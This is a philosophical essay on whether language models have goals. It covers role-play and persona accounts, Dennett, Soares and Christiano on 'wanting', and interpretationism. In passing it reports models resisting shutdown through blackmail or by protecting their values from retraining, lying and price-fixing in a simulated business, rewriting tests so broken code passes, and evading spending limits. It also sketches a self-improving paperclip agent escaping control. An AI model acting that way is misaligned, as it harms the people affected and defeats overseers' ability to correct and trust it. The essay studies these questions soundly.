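Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, turn the simulator account into a way of talking about chatbots. They compare a language model to an improviser, because it starts with a range of characters that would fit the text and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. They also suggest a simpler comparison, to an actor playing one character, but think it is slightly wrong because an actor studies a part in advance.

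They illustrate the argument with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object at the start, but the chatbot only has to give answers consistent with its earlier ones, so at each point a set of objects remains possible. Suppose it has said that the object isn't alive, fits in a drawer, belongs in a kitchen and is made of metal. The user gives up, and the chatbot names a fork. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a tin opener instead, which fits the answers equally well.

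Regenerating a reply is a good test because only the random draw differs. A network that had settled on a fork at the start would give "fork" nearly all the probability. If the revealed objects vary, neither the text nor the network's internal activity had fixed one. Shanahan and colleagues report no counts, so their example illustrates the test but doesn't show how often models fail it. Even a model that always revealed a fork might not have chosen it in advance, since "fork" might just be the most common answer.

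Shanahan and colleagues argue that just as the chatbot never commits to one object, it never commits to one well-defined role. This holds for whatever the conversation has left open. But an assigned goal is usually written in the prompt, where every regenerated reply can draw on it. They imagine a malicious user who prompts a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth. Suppose one buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows the reverse. To play the dishonest dealer well, the chatbot must mislead each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know. Its wording will vary between regenerated replies, but it can try to overcharge the buyer in every one.

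The weights can also keep parts of a character stable. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may still answer that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues expect its answers to agree when regenerated, whereas a model that is making something up will give answers that differ in meaning. They also mention that a chatbot could keep to one object in the game by recording it in a hidden monologue. Many current models write private reasoning before they answer, but this helps only if the software keeps it for later turns. Commitment therefore depends on what the text, the weights and the software preserve, and in the game as usually played, none of them records the object.

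### Role play with real tools

Shanahan and colleagues hold firmly that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions", but they reject the common inference that a goal doesn't matter if it belongs only to a character. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and a user whose money is stolen is harmed even if the thief was only playing a role. Janus makes a similar concession, citing an argument that a model's actions can be, in effect, those of an agent that kills people even if the model doesn't care about their consequences.

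Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023, reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over theirs. It could only write text, but later experiments let models act in simulated settings. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to maximise profit in a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that models from across the industry sometimes took steps such as blackmailing engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. No real person was harmed in either case, but a model connected to a real mail server could send the same blackmail email whether the network was portraying a blackmailer or was one.

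The distinction between character and network is still useful for predicting what a system will do next. A character's aim can vanish when the scene changes, and it may have no definite content. Shanahan and colleagues ask what a chatbot that role-played a wish to survive would try to save. It might be the servers, the computation serving all current users, the single conversation, or a saved copy that someone could restart later. Each answer fits some idea of what "I" refers to in the text, and the answer could differ between conversations. The distinction also affects how to remove an unwanted aim, because editing the prompt removes an aim that came from the prompt but may only hide one that came from training.

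### Whether later training settles on one character

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about networks fresh from pretraining, and said it was unclear how far their account would still apply after reinforcement learning. Alexander thought it would, and that such training left the simulator with one character, the helpful assistant. In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) examined how little of that character was defined. As *Jan's Shortform* summarises the essay, developers asked networks to predict the words of a helpful AI assistant when the training data contained no examples of one, and specified the character only through a system message and training towards a few broad virtues. Text about earlier assistants has since filled the gap, and later models learn from it. In the discussion under the essay, nostalgebraist adds that most of an assistant's noticeable traits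 either were chosen by people early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or come from models' attempts to fill in what nobody specified.

A thin character is bad for stability, because the model has to decide again in each reply what the developers left open. For example, nostalgebraist says users wonder whether the "Claude" they get this time will go along with a request. nostalgebraist wants developers to write a full person, whose refusals would be as predictable as a friend's. A commenter in the same discussion of *the void* thinks training may already have instilled some character deeply, since Claude has acted to protect its values from retraining. But the commenter doubts that this character is the assistant the developers described, because the assistant says it wouldn't resist shutdown, yet models have shown signs of resisting.

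Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, replies that people also speak as more than one character. They improvise on stage and talk differently in different company, and speaking "as yourself" also means speaking as a character you have chosen. If so, playing parts doesn't by itself rule out having goals. But a person's hunger and debts persist whichever character they play, and it is much less obvious what would persist in a language model.

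Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have collected the most evidence on how later training affects the character. In their "persona selection model", pretraining teaches the network to simulate many personas, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They credit the idea to Andreas, Janus and Shanahan, among others.

Much of their case concerns training that has unexpectedly wide effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The connection is puzzling if training only adds habits, but makes sense if it changes the network's estimate of who is speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network starts with a probability of 99% that the Assistant is well-meaning and 1% that it is malicious. A well-meaning programmer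 leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one insecure program, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34,

and after two it is about 0.96. Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the example says almost nothing about which one is speaking. Researchers who added such requests to the training prompts did find that the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious. This is Andreas's inference about authors again, except that the conclusion now persists in the weights. Marks and colleagues regard a strict reading of training as this kind of updating as somewhat too strong.

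Studies of the network's internal activity support the same conclusion. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls this wider misbehaviour is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Another group found a direction in the internal activity of several models that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before later training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could push the activity away from the Assistant's end of the direction, and the models then behaved less like assistants. So training appears to establish a default character, but a conversation can still move the model away from it.

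One example shows why a model's confessions shouldn't be taken at face value. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard goal of runaway machines in stories and thought experiments about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal, and think the network produced a secret that would suit an AI character.

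Their account risks fitting almost any behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. No ordinary person does this, and Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a coherent Assistant and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. If human-like behaviour confirms the persona and strange behaviour counts as a poor performance of it, few observations could contradict the theory. They also acknowledge that researchers may find it easier to interpret features that survive from pretraining than features that later training creates, which would bias the evidence in their favour.

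### What might stand behind the character

*The Persona Selection Model* leaves open how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the effect of several popular alignment techniques depends on the answer. Developers who give the Assistant good aims have done most of their work if the system has no goals besides the Assistant's. Otherwise, they may have left the important goal unchanged.

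People who suspect another source of goals often speak of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that cartoons show holding up a smiling mask. Colin Fraser, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), says that Claude is fake and the shoggoth is real, with motivations that are "strange and opaque", if they are motivations at all. He adds that all it wants is to produce text that is statistically likely to please the raters. This comes close to inferring a system's goal from its training objective, an unsafe step that sceptics also take when they say a model only predicts. The journalist Benj Edwards, also quoted there, takes the opposite view and calls language models "intelligence without agency", a voice that comes from no one.

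Marks and colleagues contrast the shoggoth with what they call the operating system view, in which the network runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a simulated person, and any goals are the Assistant's. They think training is likely to favour this arrangement. Pretraining has already taught the network to produce goal-directed behaviour flexibly by modelling people who have goals, and adapting that ability is easier than building another from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb into wings, flippers and hands. But AlphaZero acquired its skill through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on. As developers add more such training, there is more room for goals that don't belong to any character, so Marks and colleagues expect one of their own arguments to weaken.

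Removing the usual dialogue format gives some evidence about whether the network has goals of its own. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers that normally frame a conversation, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. A network with its own goals should presumably still pursue them in such text, but Marks and colleagues see no more sign of coherent goals there than in text from a purely pretrained network.

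A coin-flip experiment is harder to reconcile with pure prediction. In one version, a user's message promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes (a calculation about dice) if a coin lands heads, and one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water) if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue the message instead of replying to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants that varied the tasks and the sides of the coin, the model gave a substantially higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. The pretrained network from which Anthropic made the model usually gave each result a probability of about half.

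Later training had therefore given the network a leaning that showed even when someone other than the Assistant was speaking. That counts against the strict claim that a trained model only predicts. It is poor evidence for a shoggoth, though, because the leaning matches the Assistant's own preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, or that the network has learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Better evidence of something behind the character would be an aim that persisted across many different characters but belonged to none of them, and they report no such aim.

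They also describe a possibility between the shoggoth and the operating system. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users talking, and the network learns a simple mechanism that changes its persona when a user loses interest. The chatbot might be sympathetic one evening and quarrelsome the next. Neither persona aims to keep the user online, and the mechanism that chooses between them may be far too simple to have anything like a plan. Conversations would still tend to get longer, and an observer who had carefully studied each persona's goals would not have predicted it.

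## The behavioural criterion: "agent is as agent does"

The behavioural criterion counts a system as an agent if ascribing goals to it explains and predicts its behaviour well. For example, a chatbot that changes its persona whenever a user loses interest will tend to prolong conversations, even if no part of it plans to. Sceptics would deny that prolonging conversations is its goal. Their opponents would answer that it has that goal in every sense that matters if it keeps prolonging conversations however its users behave.

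### Two claims

People use the criterion to defend two claims that are easy to confuse. The metaphysical claim is that behaving like an agent is all there is to being one. On this view, a system has a goal if its behaviour fits that goal closely enough. The practical claim is that behaviour is what matters for predicting a system and limiting the harm it does.

The practical claim can hold without the metaphysical one. Suppose an accountant believes only living things can want anything. She may still refuse an AI agent access to the company's bank account because it has repeatedly found ways round its spending limit. A colleague who thinks the agent has real desires would refuse for the same reason.

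In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) accepts behaviour as a test of agency but rejects the metaphysical claim that agency consists in behaving like an agent. He compares agency with gravity. Physicists can explain how things move by assuming that gravity exists, and their success is evidence that it does, but gravity doesn't consist in that success. Similarly, if people can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, List takes this as fallible evidence that it is one.

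The modest form of the practical claim is that harmful goal-directed behaviour matters whatever produces it. Few people would deny this, and Shanahan and colleagues accept it even for characters that a model merely plays. The ambitious form adds that nobody needs to look inside the system, which doesn't follow even if the metaphysical claim is true. On that claim, whether something is an agent depends on how it would behave across all sorts of situations, and a tester has seen only some of them. Two systems that have behaved alike in every test may differ inside in ways that lead them to behave differently later.

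### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, whose work is the main philosophical source for the criterion, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, as people do when they trust an alarm clock to ring at seven. An observer taking the intentional stance works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. To predict a chess program's next move, she would have to trace currents through a processor if she took the physical stance, but she only has to work out the best move if she takes the intentional stance. Her prediction will be wrong, however, whenever the program blunders.

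In a 1981 passage that *AI Wellbeing* quotes, Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". This is the metaphysical claim applied to beliefs. List worries that, on this view, whether something is an agent seems to depend largely on how someone interprets it.

Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) addresses this worry. He held that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every bit, whether or not anyone has found the shorter description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. Someone who notices a glider can predict where it will be many steps later without calculating every cell. Dennett then imagined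 a huge arrangement of cells that works as a chess-playing computer. An observer who recognised it could predict the states of a vast number of cells, with some risk of error, just by thinking about chess.

On this account, goals are real patterns in behaviour, and an observer who misses them has to predict that behaviour much more laboriously. But Dennett also accepted that two interpreters might ascribe different beliefs to the same person, each with some errors, and that there might be no deeper fact about which of them was right. Philosophers who think of desires as inner states find this hard to accept. The disagreement matters to the practical claim only if the two interpretations predict different actions.

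### From fake plans to wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

The writer Gwern illustrated the practical claim in a 2022 story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over the World*, in which a program called Clippy tries to take over the world. The narrator repeats a sceptic's objection that Clippy only "fake-plans" and takes fake actions, which are no more real than the wetness of people in a simulated rainstorm, but adds in brackets, "The deaths, however, are real."

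The joke works because a program's actions have real consequences once it has tools, a point Shanahan and colleagues also made about role play. This supports the modest practical claim but leaves the metaphysical one open.

The joke is less convincing when applied to a model that only answers questions. Suppose a model has to choose between saying that it is okay with being turned off and saying that it isn't, and it chooses the second. It may have expressed a preference, or it may have predicted the answer the questioner expects. Either way, choosing a sentence takes no effort and overcomes no resistance. A model that merely predicted the expected answer would be unlikely to go on to do everything needed to stop people from turning it off.

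In 2023 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made this kind of resistance part of a definition. He proposed saying that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, and he made no claim about its inner states. In an example he adapted from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start to speak of its goals, even if they didn't know how it worked inside.

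Soares used the definition to answer people who said language models had turned out not to want very much and asked when those who had expected AI agents would admit it. He replied that the models of the time showed little wanting and were bad at long tasks, and that these were more or less the same fact. A long task in the real world brings surprises that nobody can plan for. A system that took up a new target after each surprise would rarely reach its original one, so a system that reliably finishes such tasks must keep returning to its target. Soares thought this connection was almost a tautology. If it holds, wanting in this sense should increase as models get better at long tasks.

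Soares also applied the definition to chess. A good chess program wins whatever moves its opponent makes. It steers the board toward checkmating its opponent, as though it had an inner goal of doing so. Soares counted this as a certain amount of wanting, and held that wanting comes in degrees.

A critic replied that the program has no information about the room where the game is played, and does nothing if its opponent tips over the board, swaps two pieces or refuses to carry out its moves. The critic concluded that Soares faced a dilemma. If the program does want to win, then knowing that an AI wants something helps very little in predicting how it will behave in the real world. If it doesn't, then a system can make excellent long-range plans without wanting anything.

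Soares can escape the dilemma if he specifies the obstacles. The program steers towards checkmate despite anything its opponent does within the rules, but it doesn't steer around any other kind of obstacle. A claim that a system wants something is incomplete without a list of the obstacles the system gets past. For a coding agent, these might include a missing software library, a failing test, a password that no longer works and an operator who tells it to stop. Getting past the first two makes an agent useful, but it is dangerous if it also gets past the last two. We can't tell whether it would from how well it handles missing libraries and failing tests.

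### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thought that Soares's definition could not support the usual arguments about danger from AI.

1. Suppose that a language model, when someone asks it how to achieve X, proposes good strategies and revises them as obstacles come up. If software carries out its proposals, the result wants X in Soares's sense.
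2. If someone asks the same model how to achieve Y, it works just as well towards Y. The person who writes the prompt therefore controls what the system wants.
3. Arguments that AI could escape human control depend on the opposite assumption. They suppose that people can't control what the system wants and can't reliably find out by testing it.
4. Success at long tasks may therefore show that a system wants things in Soares's sense, but not that it would undermine tests and safety measures.

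Christiano accused people who draw the stronger conclusion of misleadingly using "want" in two senses. A model might plan a hostile takeover for one company in the morning and advise the target on its defence in the afternoon, handling setbacks skilfully in both sessions. Nothing about this suggests that it favours either side or would mind if someone cancelled the takeover.

Defenders of the behavioural criterion can reply that the whole system may have a goal that the model alone lacks. On its own, the network behaves something like a calculator, which will work on whatever problem someone enters. Combined with a scaffold, a program that keeps asking it for the next step towards X and carries out the answers, it forms a system that keeps steering towards X. Soares had argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a complete plan in advance, so the reasoning has to continue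 as events unfold. His critics answered that people could ask the model again at each stage. A scaffold does this asking, which makes the whole system return to X after every surprise.

This reply is strong when we consider people outside the system. A rival bidder in the takeover can't edit the model's prompt, and it doesn't help him that the model would have worked for him if he had asked first. Christiano's second step is true only of whoever controls the prompt. But anyone who makes this reply also concedes much of Christiano's argument, because an AI that serves a harmful client is a different problem from an AI that nobody can control.

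Another reply is that a user can easily change the prompt between tasks, but during a task the system might treat the attempt as one more obstacle to X. Soares expected a system that was general enough at removing obstacles to treat its makers this way when they tried to shut it down. If so, even a goal that the user chose could lead the system to resist the user later. But the chess program never resists anyone who stops the game, and training could teach an agent to let a new instruction replace the old one. Christiano is right that the definition doesn't settle the matter, and finding out requires interrupting agents partway through their tasks to see what they do.

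Soares separately argued, directly against Christiano's second step, that a system trained to reach one target may end up pursuing another. His example was birth control, which makes the same point about evolution as Alexander's celibate monk. If training gave a model an aim other than its training target, a new prompt might change the task without changing the aim. Soares admitted he had offered even less argument for this claim than for his first. Supporting it would require evidence of preferences that persist when the prompt changes.

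Some of the discussion was about whether planning requires wanting anything. Soares's defenders pointed out that someone who works out a plan without wanting to carry it out still wants something, perhaps to answer an interesting question. On their view, a system that plans well for any goal people give it would probably also have goals, though not necessarily the one in the prompt. This may be true, but the system might want only to finish its current answer, and that want could end once the answer is done. A large aim also doesn't require parts with large aims. A company may pursue growth for decades while most of its staff care mainly about their pay and immediate work.

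### If everything maximises something

Critics also accused Soares's position of being trivial. In economics and decision theory, an agent's goals often take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Let *h*\* be the complete record of what some system actually did, and let *h* stand for any record of what it might have done. Now define

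U(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns the highest utility to whatever the system did. If having a goal means only that some utility function fits the behaviour, then every system has a goal, including a rock lying in a field and a chatbot that produces gibberish.

Dennett anticipated in 1981 that a goal could be ascribed even to a lectern. He imagined someone claiming that the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. The claim fits everything the lectern does, but Dennett replied that it lets nobody predict anything about the lectern that they couldn't predict already. Ascribing a goal is justified only if it improves predictions, and does so more briefly than a list of the behaviour would.

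A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in 20 steps and could take any of 16 actions at each step. Specifying one action out of 16 takes 4 bits, so a full list of what the agent did takes 80. The trivial utility function contains this same list, so it is no shorter, and nobody could write it down until the agent had finished. Now suppose an observer ascribes to the agent the goal of making the program's tests pass. If stating this goal takes 30 bits, and the goal leaves only two equally likely actions at each step, she needs 1 more bit per step to specify which one the agent took, for a total of 30 + 20 = 50 bits. She can also guess each action correctly half the time before it happens, instead of one time in sixteen.

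Her advantage grows when circumstances change. If the agent goes on to fix nine other bugs, each in the same number of steps, the lists take 800 bits altogether, while the goal and its corrections take 30 + 10 × 20 = 230. Each bug needs a new list, but the same goal applies to all of them. These savings depend on what the observer already knows about programming, so another observer might count the bits differently. Researchers have proposed numerical measures to make such comparisons more exact.

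A description that mentions goals should be compared with the best available description that doesn't, because brevity alone isn't enough to justify it. "It wants to stay where it is" is a short description of a rock and fits the facts, but "it moves only when something pushes it" is just as short and gives better predictions. If someone rolls the rock down a hill, it doesn't go back.

| System | Goal ascribed | Rival description without a goal | When circumstances change |
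|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | To stay where it is | It moves only when something pushes it | After rolling downhill, it stays at the bottom |
| Thermostat | To keep the room at 20°C | It turns the heating on below 20°C and off above | It heats for longer if a window is open, but leaves the room cold if a lamp warms its sensor |
| Chess program | To win | Its code, or an enormous list of positions and replies | It copes with moves it has never met, but does nothing if someone tips over the board |
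| Coding agent | To make the tests pass | A very long list of responses to particular errors | It may find another library if one is missing, but a new instruction may redirect it |

The thermostat is a borderline case. The goal describes its behaviour accurately, but the rule about 20°C is just as short and also covers the lamp. For the chess program, citing a goal makes the description much shorter, but only within a narrow range of situations. The coding agent can handle a much wider range, though a change of wording may divert it from its goal.

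Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, draws a similar contrast between systems trained to play chess or Go, which adapt well in a limited environment, and language models, which are more general but may change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt. Ward gives two definitions of agency and treats them as essentially equivalent. Under the first, a system is an agent to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful. Under the second, it is an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly in a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. But a chess program fits the first definition much better than the second, because describing it as trying to win is extremely useful even though it can do nothing outside chess.

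Changing a system's circumstances also helps show which goal it has. A coding agent that aims to make the tests pass will usually do the same things as one that aims to produce a working program. If the tests are faulty and the agents can edit them, the two may behave differently. An agent that rewrites a test to accept a broken program was not trying, or not mainly trying, to produce a working one. The behavioural criterion therefore gives the clearest results when someone deliberately creates a situation where goals that usually lead to the same behaviour would not. It doesn't provide a sharp line between agents and everything else, and Soares didn't think there was one.

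### Interpreting language models

Philosophers call the general view interpretationism. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain that, on this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition and apples don't. They came to the view through a puzzle about names. If language models only pass on human text, as photocopiers do, it is hard to see how a model could coin a name for something new and refer to it. The puzzle has a simple solution if models have intentions of their own.

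Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that, under interpretationism, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, even without consciousness or intelligence. A language model can therefore qualify more easily, though qualifying is less impressive. The puzzle about names gives interpretationists a reason to think that models have intentions, but not that these intentions would last beyond the sentence in which the new name appears.

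Keith Frankish, also a philosopher, points out in *What are large language models doing* (2024) that people in ordinary conversation talk for reasons. They ask a question because they want to know something and think the hearer may be able to tell them. To decide whether a chatbot is really conversing, one can therefore ask which beliefs and desires would explain what it writes. A single answer is a poor guide, because the same words might come from a wish to inform the user, a wish to please them, or no wish at all. A longer exchange gives more chances to tell these apart, for instance when the true answer is unwelcome.

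*AI Wellbeing* applies interpretationism to the inhabitant of the simulated town who planned a Valentine's Day party, and argues that her behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party as her goal. It also considers dispositionalism, a related theory on which beliefs and desires depend on all of a system's tendencies to behave. Her invitations are some evidence that she is disposed to act as someone with the relevant beliefs and desires would. But her initial description included the goal of planning a party, so it would also help to know what she would do if the venue closed or all her guests declined.

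The fullest assessment of language models by this standard is Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, published in *Philosophy of AI* in 2026. They ask whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first question and leave the second open. For an interpretationist, having beliefs requires having desires, and vice versa. A desire is a disposition to do what would bring something about if one's beliefs were true, and a belief is a disposition to do what would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A model could therefore represent the world in detail and still have no desires if its behaviour were too disorganised.

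One possible obstacle to counting language models as agents is that they can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could find a bag of crisps and pick it up with a robotic arm. They add that a person whose whole life consisted of exchanging text could still have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein's early evidence of planning comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. Mei and colleagues found that one version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change in this way, but as responder it asked for less if it had previously made the offers. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But the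 shift might be another instance of sensitivity to the prompt, since having played the other role changes the model's input but not the payoffs.

Coding agents provide better evidence, since they follow longer plans and revise plans that fail. Goldstein and Levinstein think it natural for an interpretationist to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to give users what they asked for and an intention to follow the current plan. They also give reasons for caution.

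Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set an agent's objectives, so the desires that an interpretationist ascribes depend on the user's instructions. This would be damaging if the instructions alone were enough to predict the behaviour, but usually they aren't. An agent told to "fix the login page" may discover an outdated library and replace it. To predict that, an observer has to consider what the agent is trying to do and what it has found out. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the lack of memory between sessions, which counts mainly against goals that outlast a session. Their third reason, which they take from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, is that training may give a model many shallow tendencies that compete with one another and depend on the prompt. If so, no single set of desires would describe the agent well.

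They regard sensitivity to wording as perhaps the most serious threat, because it makes a model's actions hard to see as different means to one end. They suggest that each session might produce a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess on Tuesday wants to win but has no interest in the poem that the same model wrote on Monday. This fits what most people observe, and it is enough for Christiano's argument, because the next prompt can replace a goal that exists only for one session.

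They also suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the varied behaviour. The contradictory answers would then be evidence of lying, since the model would be saying whatever suited each user. This proposal comes close to the trivial utility function, because almost any reply could count as an attempt to please somebody. It explains very little unless it rules something out. It would be stronger if it predicted which users would get which answers, and if those predictions held up when pleasing the user conflicted with something else the model was trained to do. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how well a model's strategies in games survive changes of prompt.

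They expect the question to be easier for representationalists, who follow Fodor in requiring inner states that play the right causal role. Researchers can inspect a model's inner workings completely, whereas behavioural evidence is weaker for models than for people.

List is more favourable to AI agency, and thinks there are already good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. He replies to the objection that these systems are just algorithms by arguing that the same system has several correct descriptions. A person is an arrangement of cells and also someone who votes, and the first description doesn't refute the second. By the same reasoning, it may be true that a model only outputs probabilities for the next token, but this doesn't rule out describing the whole system in terms of goals. List ascribes free will, which on his account includes agency, to the AI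 system as a whole rather than the computer that runs it, just as people ascribe it to a person rather than a brain.

List also proposes a test in which a goal controls an action if the system wouldn't have performed the action without the goal, and still would have performed it with the goal in other similar circumstances. A tester can try a version of this on a coding agent by removing the instruction to make the tests pass, then restoring it and introducing a different bug. If the agent stops repairing code in the first case and repairs the new bug in the second, the assigned goal makes the difference. This is good evidence about the whole system, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the network represents the goal, and nothing List says suggests that the goal would survive a new prompt.

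Perrier and Bennett, by contrast, argue that language-model agents struggle to satisfy any criterion of agency, because an observer must first be able to identify the agent. That means distinguishing it from its surroundings, following it through a single run, recognising it in a later run and describing it without contradiction. Several agents may share one model, and one agent may switch between different stores of memory, so it can be unclear how many agents there are.

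They consider the reply that none of this matters as long as the system works. They accept that it may matter little in some uses, and call the question largely empirical, but they expect considerable consequences in complex planning with high stakes. Their argument is effective even against someone who cares only about behaviour. A company that tests an agent in March and deploys it in June needs to know that the test results still apply. If it has since changed the prompt, the memory or the model, it may, for practical purposes, have tested a different system from the one it deploys.

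Their contrast with ordinary agents is less convincing. Perrier and Bennett say that a corporation persists because stable legal practices hold it together. If outside support can do this for a corporation, a scaffold that keeps an agent's instructions, memory and permissions fixed might do something similar for an AI system. They reply that scaffolding reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because every instruction and memory still passes through a model that is sensitive to wording. They also conjecture that making such a system more stable unavoidably makes it less versatile. They do not measure this trade-off, but they call for tests of how well agents keep their identity and goals before, during and after deployment.

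## Goal-directed behaviour without an inner goal

A system can keep arriving at the same outcome, and even recover from setbacks on the way, without any part of it representing or wanting that outcome. The chatbot whose persona changes whenever a user loses interest was one example, and there are older ones outside AI.

### A wasp and a parcel company

Female digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* stock their burrows with crickets as food for young they will never meet. A wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. The nineteenth-century French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was underground. When she came out, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. Fabre reported moving the cricket forty times with the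 same result.

The usual explanation is that each step triggers the next. A cricket at the entrance makes the wasp inspect the burrow, and finishing the inspection makes it pull the cricket in. Evolution preserved the routine because it feeds the larvae, but nothing in the wasp has to represent a fed larva. People who retell the story often leave out that Fabre found another colony whose wasps pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds, so real wasps are less mechanical than the anecdote suggests. Even the wasp in the anecdote can find a cricket that has been moved once and bring it back, though its routine fails when an experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

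Organisations can work in a similar way. Suppose the founder of a parcel company wanted to take customers from a larger rival. She introduced a bonus for dispatchers for every parcel that arrived on time, then sold her shares and retired. The dispatchers want the bonus, the drivers want to be home by six, and the new owners have barely heard of the rival. When the rival hires away some of the drivers, late deliveries reduce the bonuses, so the dispatchers redraw the routes and the company keeps gaining customers, although nobody there is aiming for that. If the rival cuts its prices instead, nobody reacts, because the bonuses don't depend on prices.

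Many real firms, unlike this one, have a strategy document that states the aim. Managers may consult it without caring about the aim, so that part of the firm represents an outcome no one there wants. AI agents are often in this position, since their prompt usually states the goal.

### The paperclip story

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, tells a story about a language model that has no wants but still produces an agent. The story begins with a builder who has trained a very capable text predictor and thinks it is safe. Training never rewarded the model for gathering resources or improving itself. It keeps no memories, and one pass through the network amounts to about ten seconds of human thought. It has no conception of itself as a particular thing in the real world, doesn't know the date or who is using it, and relies on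 many special tricks instead of one general method of reasoning.

The builder asks the model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it names two online shops. When the builder asks for a better way, the model writes a program a few lines long. The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code the model returns.

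In the story, the builder reads the program but doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if it had run. The code might have crashed or placed many orders. Or one call to the model might have suggested tracking the time left, another might have rewritten the program to pass such information on, and another might have added a database of results. Better-coordinated copies would have shut down the rest, until a self-improving system was pursuing paperclips with a ruthlessness nobody had intended.

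| Step | Premise it uses | Standing of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers with a program | Training for good answers carries over to unfamiliar questions, and a program that calls the model is a good answer to this one | Plausible for a capable model |
| Someone runs the program | People or software will execute what a model writes | False in the story, but ordinary practice with coding agents |
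| The program works towards paperclips | Every request it sends opens with a sentence stating that aim | True by construction, while later versions keep the sentence |
| The program improves itself | Many short calls to the model can find and mend the flaws of a large program | Assumed |
| It threatens everyone | It becomes capable enough before anyone stops it | Assumed |

Veedrac gets from the question to a working agent without assuming that the model wants anything. The model only has to produce the better answer, and an agent might bring in more paperclips than a shopping list. This is a good reason not to infer from a network's lack of wants that nothing people build with it will pursue a goal. But Veedrac's conclusion is narrower than the story's ending suggests. The builder asked for paperclips, and nothing in the story implies that the model would have set up an agent unasked. As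 Christiano objected to Soares, whoever writes the prompt still chooses the goal.

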